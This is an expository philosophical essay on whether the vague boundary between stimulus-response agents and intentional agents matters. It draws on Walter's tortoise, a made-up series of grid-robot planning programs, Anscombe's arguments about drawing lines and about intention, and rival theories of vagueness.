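# The boundary between stimulus-response agents and intentional agents, and whether its vagueness matters

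## What stimulus-response agents and intentional agents are

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists distinguish stimulus-response agents, which only react to what they sense, from intentional agents, which act for the sake of something. The stock example of a stimulus-response agent is a household thermostat, in which a switch closes and turns on the heating when the room cools. A person who goes out to buy milk is an intentional agent. She has a reason for going, and she would stay at home if she learned that the shop was shut. Many things fall between these two examples and people find them hard to classify, such as bacteria that swim towards food.

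Writers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* counts it as a very simple one. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that it "merely reacts". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) concludes that it falls below the paper's minimum standard for agents. Newer technology is also hard to classify. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), some recommendation systems qualify as agents and many others fall short, depending on whether they keep track of the user and work towards a definite goal.

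Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, point out that attempts to define agents formally have included thermostats and even soap bubbles, and they suspect that the concept of an agent is holding AI research back. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe answered this kind of scepticism by saying that unclear cases don't make the clear ones any less clear. How far her answer applies here depends partly on what the two kinds of agent are.

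### Stimulus-response agents

Nils Nilsson's textbook chapter *Stimulus–Response Agents* uses the name for machines that have no internal state and react only to current stimuli. Nothing inside such a machine carries over from one moment to the next, so the same reading always produces the same response. A two-column table of readings and responses therefore describes the machine completely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. It can be in either square, and that square can be clean or dirty, so there are four possible readings and the table has four rows.

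Nilsson's example is *Machina speculatrix*, a wheeled "tortoise" that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in Bristol in the late 1940s. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) called it a model of elementary reflex behaviour. It had two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch under the shell), two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes), and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. In the dark, the steering motor turned constantly, so the photocell swept the room while the machine looped along at half speed. Moderate light stopped the steering motor and ran the drive motor at full speed, so the machine headed towards the lamp. Very bright light restarted the steering motor, and the machine swerved away. When the shell struck something, the circuit began to oscillate, and the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it got free.

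Walter readily described all this as goal-seeking. Many people today would consider some of his comments over-interpretations, according to Owen Holland in *The first biologically inspired robots*, a history based on Walter's unpublished notes and photographs. The tortoise reached the lamp because of the way light acted on its motors, and nothing in its circuit registered where a movement would lead.

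Even so, the tortoise does not quite fit Nilsson's definition. After a collision the oscillation ran on briefly, and for a second or so the machine ignored lights that would otherwise have drawn it. As its batteries ran down, its amplifiers also weakened, and a light that had repelled it now attracted it. Walter hoped that this would bring the tortoise back to its hutch to recharge, but Holland found no record of the full cycle ever working. An ordinary thermostat does not quite fit the definition either. If the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, then at 68 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature passed last, so the thermostat has one bit of memory. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into memoryless ones, ones with memory but fixed rules, and ones whose rules change with their own activity. They list "on/off" thermostats as memoryless and "bang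 bang" thermostats as having memory, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's word for on/off control.

A definition that forbids memory would therefore exclude most of the standard examples. It also seems to miss what people care about when they say a thermostat merely reacts. A better definition allows memory: a stimulus-response agent is a system whose behaviour follows from rules linking what it senses to what it does, and which uses no information about that behaviour's effects.

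### Intentional agents

An intentional agent acts for the sake of an outcome, guided by how it takes things to be. Jonathan Bennett writes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. Its behaviour depends on a goal and on information about how to reach the goal, and a change in either can change what it does. A shopper who wants milk goes to the petrol station if she hears that the corner shop is shut, and stays in if she finds a carton at the back of the fridge. If she decides that she wants paint instead, she uses the same knowledge of the neighbourhood to choose a different street.

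In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley treats this flexible combination of ends and means as the mark of intentional agency. She adds that the agent must be able to make mistakes. A person who walks to a shop that turns out to be closed acts sensibly given what she believes, and she can then try another way to get what she wanted. Hurley does not require language or general concepts. She places intentional agency between stimulus-response systems and full conceptual ability, and she thinks many animals have it but plants do not.

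Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, use a stricter definition, which requires an agent to build a model of its surroundings, use the model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus when there is a 0.8 chance of rain. Getting wet counts for −10 and exercise for +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry. The expected value of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected value is higher. They concede that people seldom do this calculation, but think it roughly captures the form of many decisions. *Two kinds of purposive action* instead distinguishes an agent that cares only about the outcome from one that acts for reasons, is aware of them as reasons, and cares whether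 its action is rational. The definition of an intentional agent given above covers both.

The "intentional" in "intentional agent" concerns action, but philosophers also use the word in a technical sense that has little to do with action. Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, explains that a mental state is intentional in the technical sense if it is about something, whether or not that thing exists. A person can want to ride a unicorn, for example, even though there are no unicorns. A belief about Provence is intentional in this sense even while the believer is asleep. For the sense that concerns action, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. It reports Donald Davidson's early view that someone acts intentionally when a suitable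 pairing of attitude and belief explains the act. For example, a shopper may walk to the shop because she favours actions that get her milk and believes that walking there is such an action. Intentions are also intentional in the technical sense, since an intention to buy milk is about milk.

A thing can also serve a purpose without having one. A corkscrew is for opening bottles, but it doesn't open them in order to get at the wine. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a vending machine with two internal states, which sells a Coke for a dime in one and for a nickel in the other. He described the state in which a nickel is enough as a simple analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett replies that the machine never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel; the machine's owner is the one who wants nickels.

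### A series of programs

Real systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to see what makes a case difficult. A made-up series of nearly identical programs avoids this problem. Each program moves a robot across a grid towards a charger, one square at a time, north, south, east or west. The programs differ in search depth, the number of moves they look ahead.

The program at depth 0 reads which square it is on and looks up the move for that square in a table, without looking ahead. The programs at depths 1 to 20 use a map of the grid to plan. A program at depth *d* examines every route of up to *d* moves and counts the squares from the end of each route to the charger. It picks the route that ends nearest to the charger (the shorter, if two end equally near), makes the first move, and then starts again. If no route gets it any nearer, it stays where it is. There are 4^*d* possible sequences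 of exactly *d* moves, which is 4 at depth 1 and about a trillion at depth 20, though a programmer could use shortcuts to avoid checking them all.

Suppose the charger is two squares east of the robot, and a wall three squares long runs north to south between them, with its middle square directly in the way. The shortest way round takes six moves, during which the distance to the charger goes from 2 to 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The program at depth 1 stays put, because every available move takes it farther from the charger. The programs at depths 2, 3 and 4 also stay put, because no route of four moves or fewer ends closer than two squares away. At depth 5 the program finds a route that ends one square from the charger, so it sets off. The depth at which we would draw a line on this basis depends on the room. If the wall is one square longer at each end, the programs at depths 5 and 6 get stuck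 too, and depth 7 is the first to go round.

A designer who knows the room can also fill in the depth-0 table so that it takes the robot round the wall by the same six moves. Someone watching the robot in that room could not tell whether it was running the table or the depth-20 program. But if the charger moves, the program needs only the new location, while the table keeps sending the robot to the old one until someone rewrites it. Russell and Norvig make the same point about an automated taxi. A taxi that works from a goal needs only a new destination to go somewhere new, but one that works from rules about when to turn needs new rules.

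The designer could have written a bigger table, with a row for every position of the charger. On a ten-by-ten grid that takes only 9,900 rows, but allowing for every arrangement of walls on the other 98 squares multiplies the number by 2^98. Nilsson's later chapter *Agents That Plan* treats this as a trade between memory and computation, since a reactive machine stores answers that its designer, learning or evolution has already worked out. The memory needed to store them all grows very quickly. Russell and Norvig estimate that a complete table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a system that does well across many complex situations cannot be a bare table, and must somehow encode how the value of an outcome varies with what the system does. So a table that matches a planner everywhere is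 possible in principle, but not in practice outside toy worlds.

Besides depth, programs differ in whether they remember where they have been, whether they learn, and whether they have an accurate map, a map with errors, or no map. Some have the charger's location built in, while others accept any destination. These features do not always go together, and writers disagree about which of them matters. Kagan and colleagues hold that genuine agency requires rules that change with the system's own activity. The program at depth 20 seems to fail that test despite looking far ahead, because its rules never change. Learning alone doesn't make a system a planner either, since a system can learn the entries in a table and then only look them up.

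### Clear cases, borderline cases and vagueness

The program at depth 0 is a stimulus-response agent. It has a table and makes no use of where its moves lead. The program at depth 20, with a map and a destination that anyone can change, is an intentional agent on the broad definition, because where each move leads explains why the program makes it. (People who require an awareness of reasons will disagree, and would put the shopper at that end of the series instead.) Both programs are clear cases, meaning that each falls well to one side of the boundary, wherever exactly it runs. People who draw the line at depth 2 classify both programs the same way as people who draw it at depth 9.

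The depth-1 program is harder to classify. Unlike the table, it works out what its moves will bring about. But it does so only by checking which neighbouring square is closest to the charger, and in an open room the rule "if the charger is to the east, go east" produces much the same behaviour. The program could as easily be described as following a compactly written reflex as consulting consequences. This makes it a borderline case, one where neither applying a term nor withholding it is clearly right. Finding out more about the program would not help, since we could see every line of its code and still be unsure. People are also unsure what to call a sealed box with unknown code inside, but opening the box might settle that.

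A term is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall", "bald" and "intentional agent" do. From depth 1 upwards, each program differs from the next by a single number in the code, so the series suits a sorites argument, which moves by small and seemingly harmless steps from a clear case to an absurd conclusion. "Intentional agent" is also vague in more than one direction. Suppose one program looks twelve moves ahead but can only target a charger, while another looks three moves ahead but can pursue any target. Both are some way from the table, and there is no single scale for deciding which is further.

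Much of the disagreement over whether a thermostat is an agent comes from people using the word in different senses, rather than from vagueness. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which plainly includes the thermostat. They say the word is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. They add that a pocket calculator could count as one, though calling it that would hardly help anyone understand it. The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what is known about its state. Kagan and colleagues want "agent" to mean something narrower. People can clear up this sort of disagreement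 by saying which sense they mean, but the program at depth 1 is still hard to classify after everyone has agreed on the definition.

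## Anscombe's answer to the question where to draw the line

Anscombe answered the demand for an exact line in two essays about killing in war. In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe, who taught philosophy there, opposed the degree, lost the vote and put her case in a privately printed pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956). She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, and that Truman had done this. By "innocent" she meant "not harming", which covers everyone who neither fights nor supplies fighters with the means of fighting, regardless of personal guilt. A conscript under arms is not innocent in this sense even while he sleeps, but he becomes innocent when he surrenders.

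Anscombe was writing against the idea, which had spread during the war, that modern war is "indivisible". On this view, anyone who bought a postage stamp, grew a potato or cooked a meal was contributing to the war effort, so there were no non-participants and it was senseless to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets. People reason in a similar way when they suspect that "agent" is an empty word because they cannot define it without including thermostats and soap bubbles.

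Anscombe's remarks about drawing a line come in a discussion of bombing. Someone who attacks munitions factories as carefully as he can will certainly kill some civilians, and Anscombe does not count this as murder. Someone who targets a whole populated area because he cannot hit the factory alone cannot say that the people there died by accident, and she does count this as murder. She then imagines an objector who asks where she will draw the line and says that an exact line is impossible. She calls this "a common and absurd argument against drawing any line". She grants that drawing one may be very difficult and that there are obviously borderline cases, but says that wherever the line is, some things are well to one side of it.

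A few sentences later she makes the same point about who counts as innocent. She does not think a farmer who grows wheat that soldiers may eat is supplying them with the means of fighting. She admits that this line, too, may be hard to draw, but a person can be unsure where the line is and still be quite sure that a particular case is well over it. Earlier in the pamphlet she had put off defining "innocent", saying that she did not need a definition to judge Hiroshima.

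*War and Murder* (Anscombe 1961) draws a different line, between what a person intends and what he merely foresees. The principle of double effect, which Anscombe defends, depends on this distinction. As she states the principle, someone is not a murderer if a death was neither his aim nor his chosen means, and if his only alternative was to do something absolutely forbidden. She grants that the distinction is subtle in some cases. For example, Christian moral theologians taught that a man defending himself may not seek his attacker's death but may, if he has no other defence, use violence that will in fact kill. It is hard to say what intention he must lack, other than a wish that the attacker should die.

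In other cases she finds the distinction very clear. A man who goes to prison rather than do something he thinks wrong knows he will lose his job, but no reasonable person would say he loses it intentionally. A doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could well kill him, and everyone understands that this differs from giving the drug in order to kill. Later in the essay she lists some "sophistical arguments", the first of which is the demand to know where to draw the line. She answers it with a remark she attributes to Dr Johnson, without giving a reference, that the existence of twilight does not prevent us from telling day from night. She says it can be hard to tell a means from something inseparable from it, but that the obliteration bombing of a city is not a borderline case.

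### The steps of the argument

The objector argues that because no one can draw an exact line between murder and other killing in war, no one should draw any line. Anscombe rejects this inference.

1. There are borderline cases between murder and other killing in war, and it may be very difficult to say exactly where the line runs.
2. Even so, some cases lie well to one side, wherever exactly the line runs.
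3. People can classify those cases correctly without knowing exactly where the line runs.
4. The bombing of Hiroshima lies well to the side of murder.
5. So people can correctly call it murder without drawing an exact line.

Johnson's remark supports the second and third steps by giving an example of a distinction that has both borderline and clear cases, but it does not support the fourth. Anscombe bases the fourth step on the claim that Truman chose the deaths of the inhabitants as his means of ending the war. A person could accept everything she says about twilight and still dispute that claim. She mentions a schoolmaster who told a Catholic boy that the victims in the two bombed cities had been there by accident. She replies, without mentioning vagueness, that it is nonsense to pretend that you do not intend the means you take to your end.

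Anscombe's objector says that an exact line is impossible, while she says only that drawing one may be very difficult. She does not say whether there is an exact line that nobody can find, which theories of vagueness disagree about.

Her line-drawing argument concerned killing in war, and she did not apply it to programs. Applied to them, the argument would be that the program at depth 1 is a borderline case, but that this gives us no reason to doubt that the table at depth 0 is a stimulus-response agent or that the program at depth 20 is an intentional one. As in the original argument, the claim that these two cases are clear needs separate support. For the table this is easy, since it contains nothing about where its moves lead. For the program at depth 20 we need an account of what it is to act for the sake of something. Anscombe published one the year after the pamphlet. It became so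 influential that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates her and Davidson with the usual narrow sense of "agency", in which it means performing intentional actions.

### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (2004) separates this sense from two others. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and we ask why, we may want his evidence, such as a sign he saw. If the lights go out and we ask why, we want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture and we ask why, we usually want his reason, such as needing more coffee, and this is Anscombe's sense. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, Daniel Dennett draws a similar contrast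 between "how come?" and "what for?". We can ask how come planets are round, but not what they are round for, because they are not round for any reason.

It would be circular to define intentional action by the question "Why?" and then explain the question as a request for the agent's reason for acting. To avoid this, Anscombe starts with answers that refuse the question by showing that it does not apply, such as "I did not know I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He can then give this answer if we ask why he is sawing Smith's plank, but not if we ask why he is sawing. The same act is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under the description "sawing Smith's plank."

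The question also fails to apply if the movement was involuntary. But "involuntary" is too close in meaning to "unintentional" to explain it, so Anscombe turns to how people know about their own movements. A person normally knows whether her knee is bent without looking or relying on a tingle. Anscombe calls this non-observational knowledge. People also know in this way about the jerk the body sometimes gives as they drop off to sleep, but they do not know its cause in this way. This difference lets Anscombe pick out one class of involuntary movements without using the word "involuntary".

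Some answers to "Why?" accept that the question applies. In Speaks's summary, these can mention something in the past that the agent regards as good or bad ("he killed my brother"), interpret the action ("out of friendship"), or mention something in the future ("to get milk"). Anscombe adds that "for no particular reason" also accepts the question, just as "none" accepts the question of how much money I have in my pocket. Someone who is doodling can therefore be acting intentionally without any further purpose. But the answer does not always make sense. If a man hunted out all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof and said he had no particular reason, we would not understand him.

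Anscombe also argues that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question and no intentional action. Speaks objects that in a world containing only a single idle action, perhaps nobody would have the concept of intentional action, but it does not follow that the action would be unintentional. Even if he is right, her argument suggests why a program that picks its moves at random is not like a person doodling. The person does other things for reasons and could have had a reason for doodling.

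The answer to "Why?" often redescribes the same action, and we can then ask "Why?" again. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Anscombe's example of a man at a pump. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling a house's water supply. In the full example, someone has poisoned the water. The man may be trying to kill the people who live in the house, or he may know about the poison but say that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe says that this reply does not mark the poisoning as intentional, so he foresees it without intending it. She relies on this distinction between foreseeing and intending in *War and Murder*. But she also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying what it is.

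### Does the question pick out intentional action?

Speaks thinks that Anscombe's attempt to mark off intentional action fails. He takes her to hold that a person does something intentionally when she knows without observation both that she is doing it and what is causing it, and he offers counterexamples. If a man tries to make ten carbon copies at once and succeeds, he makes them intentionally, but he doesn't know without observation that he is making them, since he has to check. A self-deceived person may act intentionally but be quite wrong about why. And a dizzy person may know without observation that she is falling and that dizziness is the cause, though she doesn't fall intentionally. Speaks keeps only the weaker claim that a person who does something intentionally must be doing something she believes she is doing.

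The remark about twilight does not defend the test against these examples. Falling over from dizziness is clearly unintentional, so a test that counts it as intentional misclassifies a clear case. Anscombe does better if we judge her by the list of answers. "Because I was dizzy" is not on the list, because it mentions no past good or harm, offers no interpretation of the action and gives no future aim. The self-deceived man's answer is false, but the question still applies to him. However, we need some grasp of reasons to recognise which answers belong on the list, so the question can help people who already have the concept to recognise intentional action, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to build a detector.

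### Section 15: from being startled to taking revenge

In section 15 of *Intention*, Anscombe distinguishes reasons from what she calls mental causes. A mental cause is something the agent perceives, thinks or feels that leads to what he does. In her clearest examples, a person knocks a cup off the table because something made her jump, which is a mere mental cause, and a man kills someone for killing his brother, which is a reason. Both people can explain what happened by mentioning an earlier event, and both know without investigation which event it was. But the man regards the earlier event as a harm that he is avenging, whereas the startled person need not think anything about what made her jump.

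Many cases lie between these. Anscombe considers someone who says "I put it down because he told me to", and a guest who hangs his hat on a peg because his host told him to. The host's words led to the action, as a mental cause does, but they also gave the guest a reason, which he accepted. Anscombe is not persuaded that the words count as a reason just because he had to understand them, since a person may also waggle his forefingers at his temples because someone else is doing it, with no sentence to understand. She says that turning round when someone shouts "Boo!" does not fall clearly on either side. If we had to choose between "reason" and "cause", we would probably go by how sudden the movement was.

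As a rough rule, she says, the more someone describes an action as a mere response, the more inclined we are to speak of a cause. We are more inclined to speak of a reason when the agent dwells on the significance of what he responded to, or when thoughts and questions surround the response. She adds that we treat something as a reason if we can argue against it in the right way. Telling a jumpy person to see a doctor is not arguing against a reason. If a man did something because someone told him to, we can ask why he does what that person says. He may reply that the person is his father, or that he would have suffered for refusing, and such replies place the order among his reasons.

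Anscombe concludes that the distinction between reasons and causes has no point in very many cases but does in others, and that the "full-blown" cases are the right ones to learn it from. In her summary in the contents pages of *Intention*, she writes that the distinction "is not sharp" in some cases. Speaks takes her to mean that some things are clearly reasons, some are clearly causes, and some are both. That reading fits the guest with the hat better than the person who turns round at "Boo!", because in the second case we hesitate to apply either word, as we do with borderline cases generally.

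This scale closely resembles the boundary between stimulus-response agents and intentional agents. The startled person is at the end where a stimulus produces a movement, and so is Walter's tortoise when bright light makes it swerve. The middle is vague in more than one way, because the suddenness of a response, the understanding behind it and the thoughts around it can vary separately. The programs can likewise differ in search depth, memory and the range of goals they accept.

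But Anscombe's scale classifies actions, and we want to classify the systems that perform them. A person who jumps and knocks over a cup is still an intentional agent, even though she didn't knock it over intentionally, and a moment later she may fetch a cloth to mop up the tea. To get from the scale to the boundary we need a further assumption, for example that a system is an intentional agent if enough of what it does is done for reasons, and "enough" is vague too.

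Revenge also fits awkwardly with the definition of an intentional agent as one that acts for the sake of an outcome, because the avenger's reason is about the past. Anscombe accepts that an intentional action can have such a reason, but argues that there could be no intentional action unless people sometimes acted with a further end in view.

### Animals

Anscombe says that cats have intentions, even though they cannot answer the question "Why?" *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) traces this view to a disagreement with her teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had offered a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe objected to the word "expression", and said that one might as well call a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop. She held that expressing an intention is a matter of convention, usually linguistic, and that a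 cat has no such conventions. But she thought the cat still intends to catch the bird, because we describe its behaviour as we describe intentional action. If someone asks why the cat is crouching and slinking along, we say that it is stalking the bird and point out that its eye is fixed on it.

In a later paper, *Under a Description*, Anscombe discusses a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets stuck because someone has smeared the twig with lime. The bird landed on the twig intentionally but did not land in the lime intentionally, even though there was only one landing. The bird does not need to think about descriptions for this to be true. In her view, it is irrelevant that birds don't use language.

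Commentators disagree about what entitles us to pick one description over another. According to Richter, Richard Moran and Martin Stone argue that expressing an intention in words sets a standard for judging whether what the agent then does is correct or mistaken. Martin Gustafsson replies that this makes the intentions of animals a human fiction, since animals never put theirs into words. He thinks we rely on knowing what is good for that kind of animal, such as pecking at seed. Richter thinks we don't need this knowledge, because we can see that a dog is trying to eat chocolate, although chocolate can poison dogs, and we can see that a bird is after seed even if we don't know its species. He concludes that at least some of the time we can find out what an animal intends by watching it.

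Richter seems right about dogs and chocolate, but part of the reason may be that people have seen dogs pursue food in many ways. We can infer much less from a single movement. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency*, a thesis that adapts her theory to animals, aims to distinguish what animals do from both plant growth and the self-conscious action of adult humans. This allows for intentional action by agents that can't state their reasons, and a program that doesn't use language could qualify only if such action is possible.

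### Asking a program why

Suppose the program at depth 20 sends its robot north when the charger is to the east, and someone asks why. We can answer that the robot is going round the wall to reach the charger. Like the answer about the cat, this gives a further thing the robot is doing in going north. The lesson of the bird also applies if the map leaves out a hole in the floor and the robot drives into it. The robot was heading for the charger, where the program was trying to send it, and for the hole only by mistake.

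But an observer would find it just as natural to say this of the depth-0 table filled in for that room, which produces the same moves. To tell the two apart, the observer has to move the charger or the wall, or read the code. Anscombe might have resisted reading the code as a general method, since she denies in section 19 of *Intention* that any extra feature present at the time makes an action intentional. Speaks replies that her argument has limited scope. He thinks it may work against physical features of the agent considered on their own, but he leaves open whether an intention that causes the movement in the right way could make the action intentional.

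Computer scientists already ask versions of the question. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a method for explaining opaque programs. The method scores each possible intention in each state of the program, and attributes the intention if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Users can then ask what the program intends to do, how it will do it, and why it is taking one action rather than another. The people who apply the method supply the answers, not the program, just as we supply the answer about the cat. Whether the answers are true depends on whether the scores track anything that guides the program, and producing an answer does not show that the scores do.

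Some philosophers deny that any machine could qualify. *Machine Intentions* sets out Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that no machine can be an agent in its own right, because such an agent must be able to form intentions and no machine can. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether any one sense of "forming an intention" is both required for agency and impossible for a machine. If forming an intention requires being able to say "I am going to do this", a cat can't form one either. If it requires only what the stalking cat has, we need a separate reason to think that no machine could have it.

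Language models, unlike cats, can answer the question in words, but *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that they do not attribute actions to themselves or genuinely deliberate. One of its reasons is that they choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. This randomness is weak evidence that they do not act for the sake of something. If the program at depth 20 chose at random between two equally short routes, it would still be heading for the charger. But the paper is mainly about free action and moral responsibility, which may well require abilities that cats lack.

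The paper makes a stronger point when it does not accept the reasons a model produces as proof of deliberation. Anscombe didn't take people's word for their intentions either. In *War and Murder* she attacks the idea that a bomber who kills civilians as a means of winning can make their deaths accidental by telling himself that he intends something else. Similarly, a model's statement that it moved the robot north to get round the wall does not show that this is why the robot went north. To find out, we could take the wall away and see whether the model sends the robot straight to the charger.

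## What vagueness does and does not undermine

A short argument seems to show that the table at depth 0 and the planner at depth 20 belong on the same side of the boundary, even though they look like clear cases on opposite sides.

1. The program at depth 0 is not an intentional agent.
2. If a program is not an intentional agent, letting it look one move further ahead does not make it one.
3. So the program at depth 20 is not an intentional agent.

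Applying the second premise twenty times leads from the first line to the last. This is a sorites argument, named after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. In the ancient original, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a grain never makes one. The argument also works in reverse. The program at depth 20 is an intentional agent, and removing one move of search never stops a program from being one, so the bare table is an intentional agent too. Anyone who accepted both arguments would have to say that every program in the series is an intentional agent and that none is.

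According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs a series of cases along a dimension relevant to the term, where neighbours differ only slightly and the term applies at one end but not at the other. We can break up the step from depth 0 to depth 1, which may look too big because the program swaps its table for a map and starts to work out where its moves lead. On a ten-by-ten grid with a fixed charger, the table has 99 rows. One program could use the table on 98 squares and look one move ahead on the other, the next could look ahead on two squares, and so on. None of these 99 changes seems big enough to turn a stimulus-response agent into an intentional one.

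The logician George Boolos pointed out that the general premise in such arguments is absurd even before we work through the steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains. Here, the premise directly implies that if the table is not an intentional agent, neither is the program at depth 20. But in standard logic, rejecting the premise that one more move never makes the difference means accepting that somewhere one more move does, and most people don't want to accept that either.

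### Four diagnoses

Epistemicists do accept it. They hold that vague terms have exact boundaries and that we can't find out where they are. Perhaps the first intentional agent in the series is the program at depth 4, in which case the second premise fails between depths 3 and 4. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, thinks that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the term, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He also argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, so a person can know that a program is an intentional agent only if very similar programs are intentional agents too. If the boundary is at depth 4, someone who calls that program an intentional agent is right by luck, since she would probably have said the same about the program at depth 3. She can know that the program at depth 20 is an intentional agent because the programs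 at nearby depths are too.

Even epistemicists admit that their view is hard to believe. We can read every line of the depth-4 program, so it seems odd that there is a further fact about it that nobody could ever discover. The philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational man could fear that he had just crossed the threshold of old age. Epistemicists can reply by imagining someone who is willing to bet, at each of the twenty steps, that the boundary is not there. If the ends are clear and standard logic is right, she must lose one of her bets, although the bookmaker can't tell her which. So she ought to give each possible position of the boundary at least a small probability.

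Supervaluationists think that a vague term has many acceptable exact definitions, and that we have never chosen between them. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable definition, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose "intentional agent" has nine acceptable definitions, which set the minimum search depth at 1, 2, and so on up to 9. Then the program at depth 20 meets all nine definitions and the table meets none. The program at depth 5 meets five of them, so the claim that it is an intentional agent is neither true nor false.

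On this view the second premise is false, because every acceptable definition puts the line somewhere, but no single step from one depth to the next is false. "If the program at depth 4 is not an intentional agent, neither is the program at depth 5" fails only on the definition with a minimum of 5 and holds on the other eight. Supervaluationists therefore have to say that intentional agency begins at some depth, but they can't truly say of any particular depth that it begins there. They deny that this amounts to a sharp boundary. Michael Tye objects to the idea of truth behind this view, because he thinks a sentence that would be true however we made it exact may still not be true as it stands.

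A third group of theorists treats truth as a matter of degree, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose "This program is an intentional agent" has degree 0 at depth 0, gains 0.1 with each extra move, and stays at 1 from depth 10 onwards. In a common system that goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if P, then Q" is completely true unless Q is less true than P, in which case its degree is 1 minus the difference. "This program is not an intentional agent" has degree 0.6 at depth 4 and 0.5 at depth 5, so the step between them is 0.9 true. The first ten of the twenty steps all have that value, and the other ten are completely true. Each step seems acceptable because it is at least nearly true, but the losses add up, and by depth 10 "This program is not an intentional agent" is completely false.

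Critics ask where these numbers come from. They also object to the usual rule for "or", which gives the whole sentence the value of its truer part. Under that rule, "The program at depth 5 either is an intentional agent or isn't" is only half true, though it seems safe to assert. Numbers also put everything in a single order, which doesn't suit programs that differ in both search depth and the range of goals they accept.

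In *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990), Mark Sainsbury argues that it is a mistake to look for boundaries of any sort, because a concept can sort things without drawing a line, sharp or blurred. In a picture of the colour spectrum, the colours are plainly different, yet we can't find the place where one stops and the next starts. He suggests that we think of concepts as magnetic poles rather than pigeon-holes, with some things clustering firmly around each pole and others only loosely attached. Such concepts tend to come in opposed groups, like child and adult, and people learn them from good examples. A new pole can attract things away from the old ones, so people apply "young" and "old" differently when they can also use "middle-aged".

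Sainsbury's diagnosis of the sorites depends on the difference between not requiring a distinction and forbidding it. An art shop may put its paints on a red shelf and a yellow shelf, even though the last tube on one is almost the same colour as the first tube on the other. The concept of red neither requires nor forbids dividing the tubes there. Similarly, nothing requires us to classify the programs at depths 4 and 5 differently, but the sorites arguer is wrong to conclude from this that we must always classify them alike. Sainsbury admits that he has not provided a logic for such concepts, so his view is less complete than the other three.

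### What the four views have in common

These theorists agree about the ends of the series but disagree about the middle. With the figures above, their verdicts on "This program is an intentional agent" are as follows.

| View | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | False | True or false, but nobody can know which | True |
| Supervaluationism | False | Neither true nor false | True |
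| Degrees of truth | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sainsbury | We must not say it | We may say it or not | We must say it |

Someone can therefore accept Anscombe's reply without first choosing a theory of vagueness. But the agreement among these theories is not independent evidence that the program series has clear ends. A sorites series needs clear cases at both ends, so anyone who uses the program series to illustrate the theories has already assumed that it has them.

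A few philosophers accept the sorites argument in one direction. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued in 1979 that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. Much earlier, Gottlob Frege had called concepts without sharp limits "meaningless from the logical point of view", a remark that Franklin (2013) quotes and disputes. If Unger and Wheeler are right, there are no intentional agents, but there are no stimulus-response agents either, because that term is also vague. Their argument therefore cannot support classifying everything as a stimulus-response agent.

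### The edges of the borderline region

It is also unclear where the borderline cases begin and end, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The program at depth 1 is a borderline case and the program at depth 20 is not, but it is unclear which program is the last borderline case. Sorting the series into stimulus-response agents, borderline cases and intentional agents therefore leaves two unclear boundaries instead of one.

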